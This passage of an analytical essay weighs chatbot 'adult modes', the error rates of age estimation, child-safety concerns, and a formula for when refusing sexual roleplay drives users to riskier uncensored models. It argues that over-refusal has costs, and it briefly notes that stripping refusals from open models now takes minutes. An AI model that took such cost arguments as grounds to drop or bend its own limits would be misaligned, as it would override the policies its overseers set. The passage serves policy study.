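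OpenAI also had trouble keeping children out. It planned to estimate ages from behaviour instead of checking identity documents, and in internal tests the system was wrong about 10% of the time. If that error rate were the same for adults and minors, a service with 100 million users, a tenth of them under 18, would treat about 1 million minors as adults and 9 million adults as minors.

| | Treated as adults | Treated as minors |
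|---|---|---|
| 90 million adults | 81 million | 9 million |
| 10 million minors | 1 million | 9 million |

A million minors could then use the adult mode, while nine million adults would still get refusals. The company could require stronger evidence of adulthood, which would keep out more minors but block more adults. Identity checks would be more accurate, but an adult who wants to write erotica and cares about privacy might prefer an open model to submitting a passport.

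Blocking sexual content does not by itself make a chatbot safe for children. In October 2026, the child-safety group Common Sense Media called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after the chatbot failed in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). If a version meant for teenagers still has such problems, a version with an adult mode would need at least as much care.

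### When a refusal does more harm than good

Suppose that a service refuses sexual roleplay, and that some of the people who wanted it go elsewhere while the others give up. Counting only harm to these users, the refusal makes things worse if

share who go elsewhere × (risk elsewhere ÷ risk if the service had allowed it) > 1

If 10% of refused users go elsewhere and the risk there is five times as high, refusing halves the harm (0.1 × 5 = 0.5). If 30% go, refusing increases the harm by half (0.3 × 5 = 1.5). Nobody knows the share who leave or the difference in risk well enough to say which case is closer to the truth.

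The formula leaves out several effects. Adults who give up after a refusal lose something they enjoyed, which counts against refusing. But a famous chatbot with an adult mode would attract people who would never have looked for one, including some of the minors the age check misses. Minors who are refused may also go to sites with no checks.

The risk also depends on what people do after they leave. A woman who installs an uncensored model to write love scenes does not start wanting malware just because the model would write it. The main danger to her is probably that nobody would notice if she became dependent or suicidal. A private model is therefore riskier for some companion users, but hardly riskier for a novelist who needs one violent chapter.

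The claim also has an indirect version, in which ordinary adults who want fiction give hobbyists a reason to make uncensored models that the few people with criminal plans can then download. If closed services refused less, fewer hobbyists might make them. This argument was more persuasive when removing refusals took skill and effort. A program can now do it in minutes, so a determined criminal no longer depends on a community of roleplayers, though that community still makes the files easier to find.

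Replika may already have some of the data needed to test whether refusals drive users away. People who joined in the last days of January 2023 regained access to erotic roleplay in March, while those who joined a few days later did not. The two groups were probably very similar otherwise, so comparing how many stayed would show how much the refusals mattered. The company would have to publish the figures, and someone would have to survey the users who left to find out where they went.

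A service that introduced an adult mode could test whether refusals drive users away by offering the mode to a random half of its verified adult users. Researchers could then ask both halves, with a list experiment if necessary, whether they also use uncensored models. If the half without the adult mode used them no more often, refusals would not be driving many people away. A panel of volunteers who share their browsing as well as their chats could show what people do in the hour after a refusal, such as reword the request, try another closed service or download an uncensored model. Both studies would have to leave out minors, so the effect of an adult mode on them would need separate evidence, such as how many get past the age check and what they encounter.
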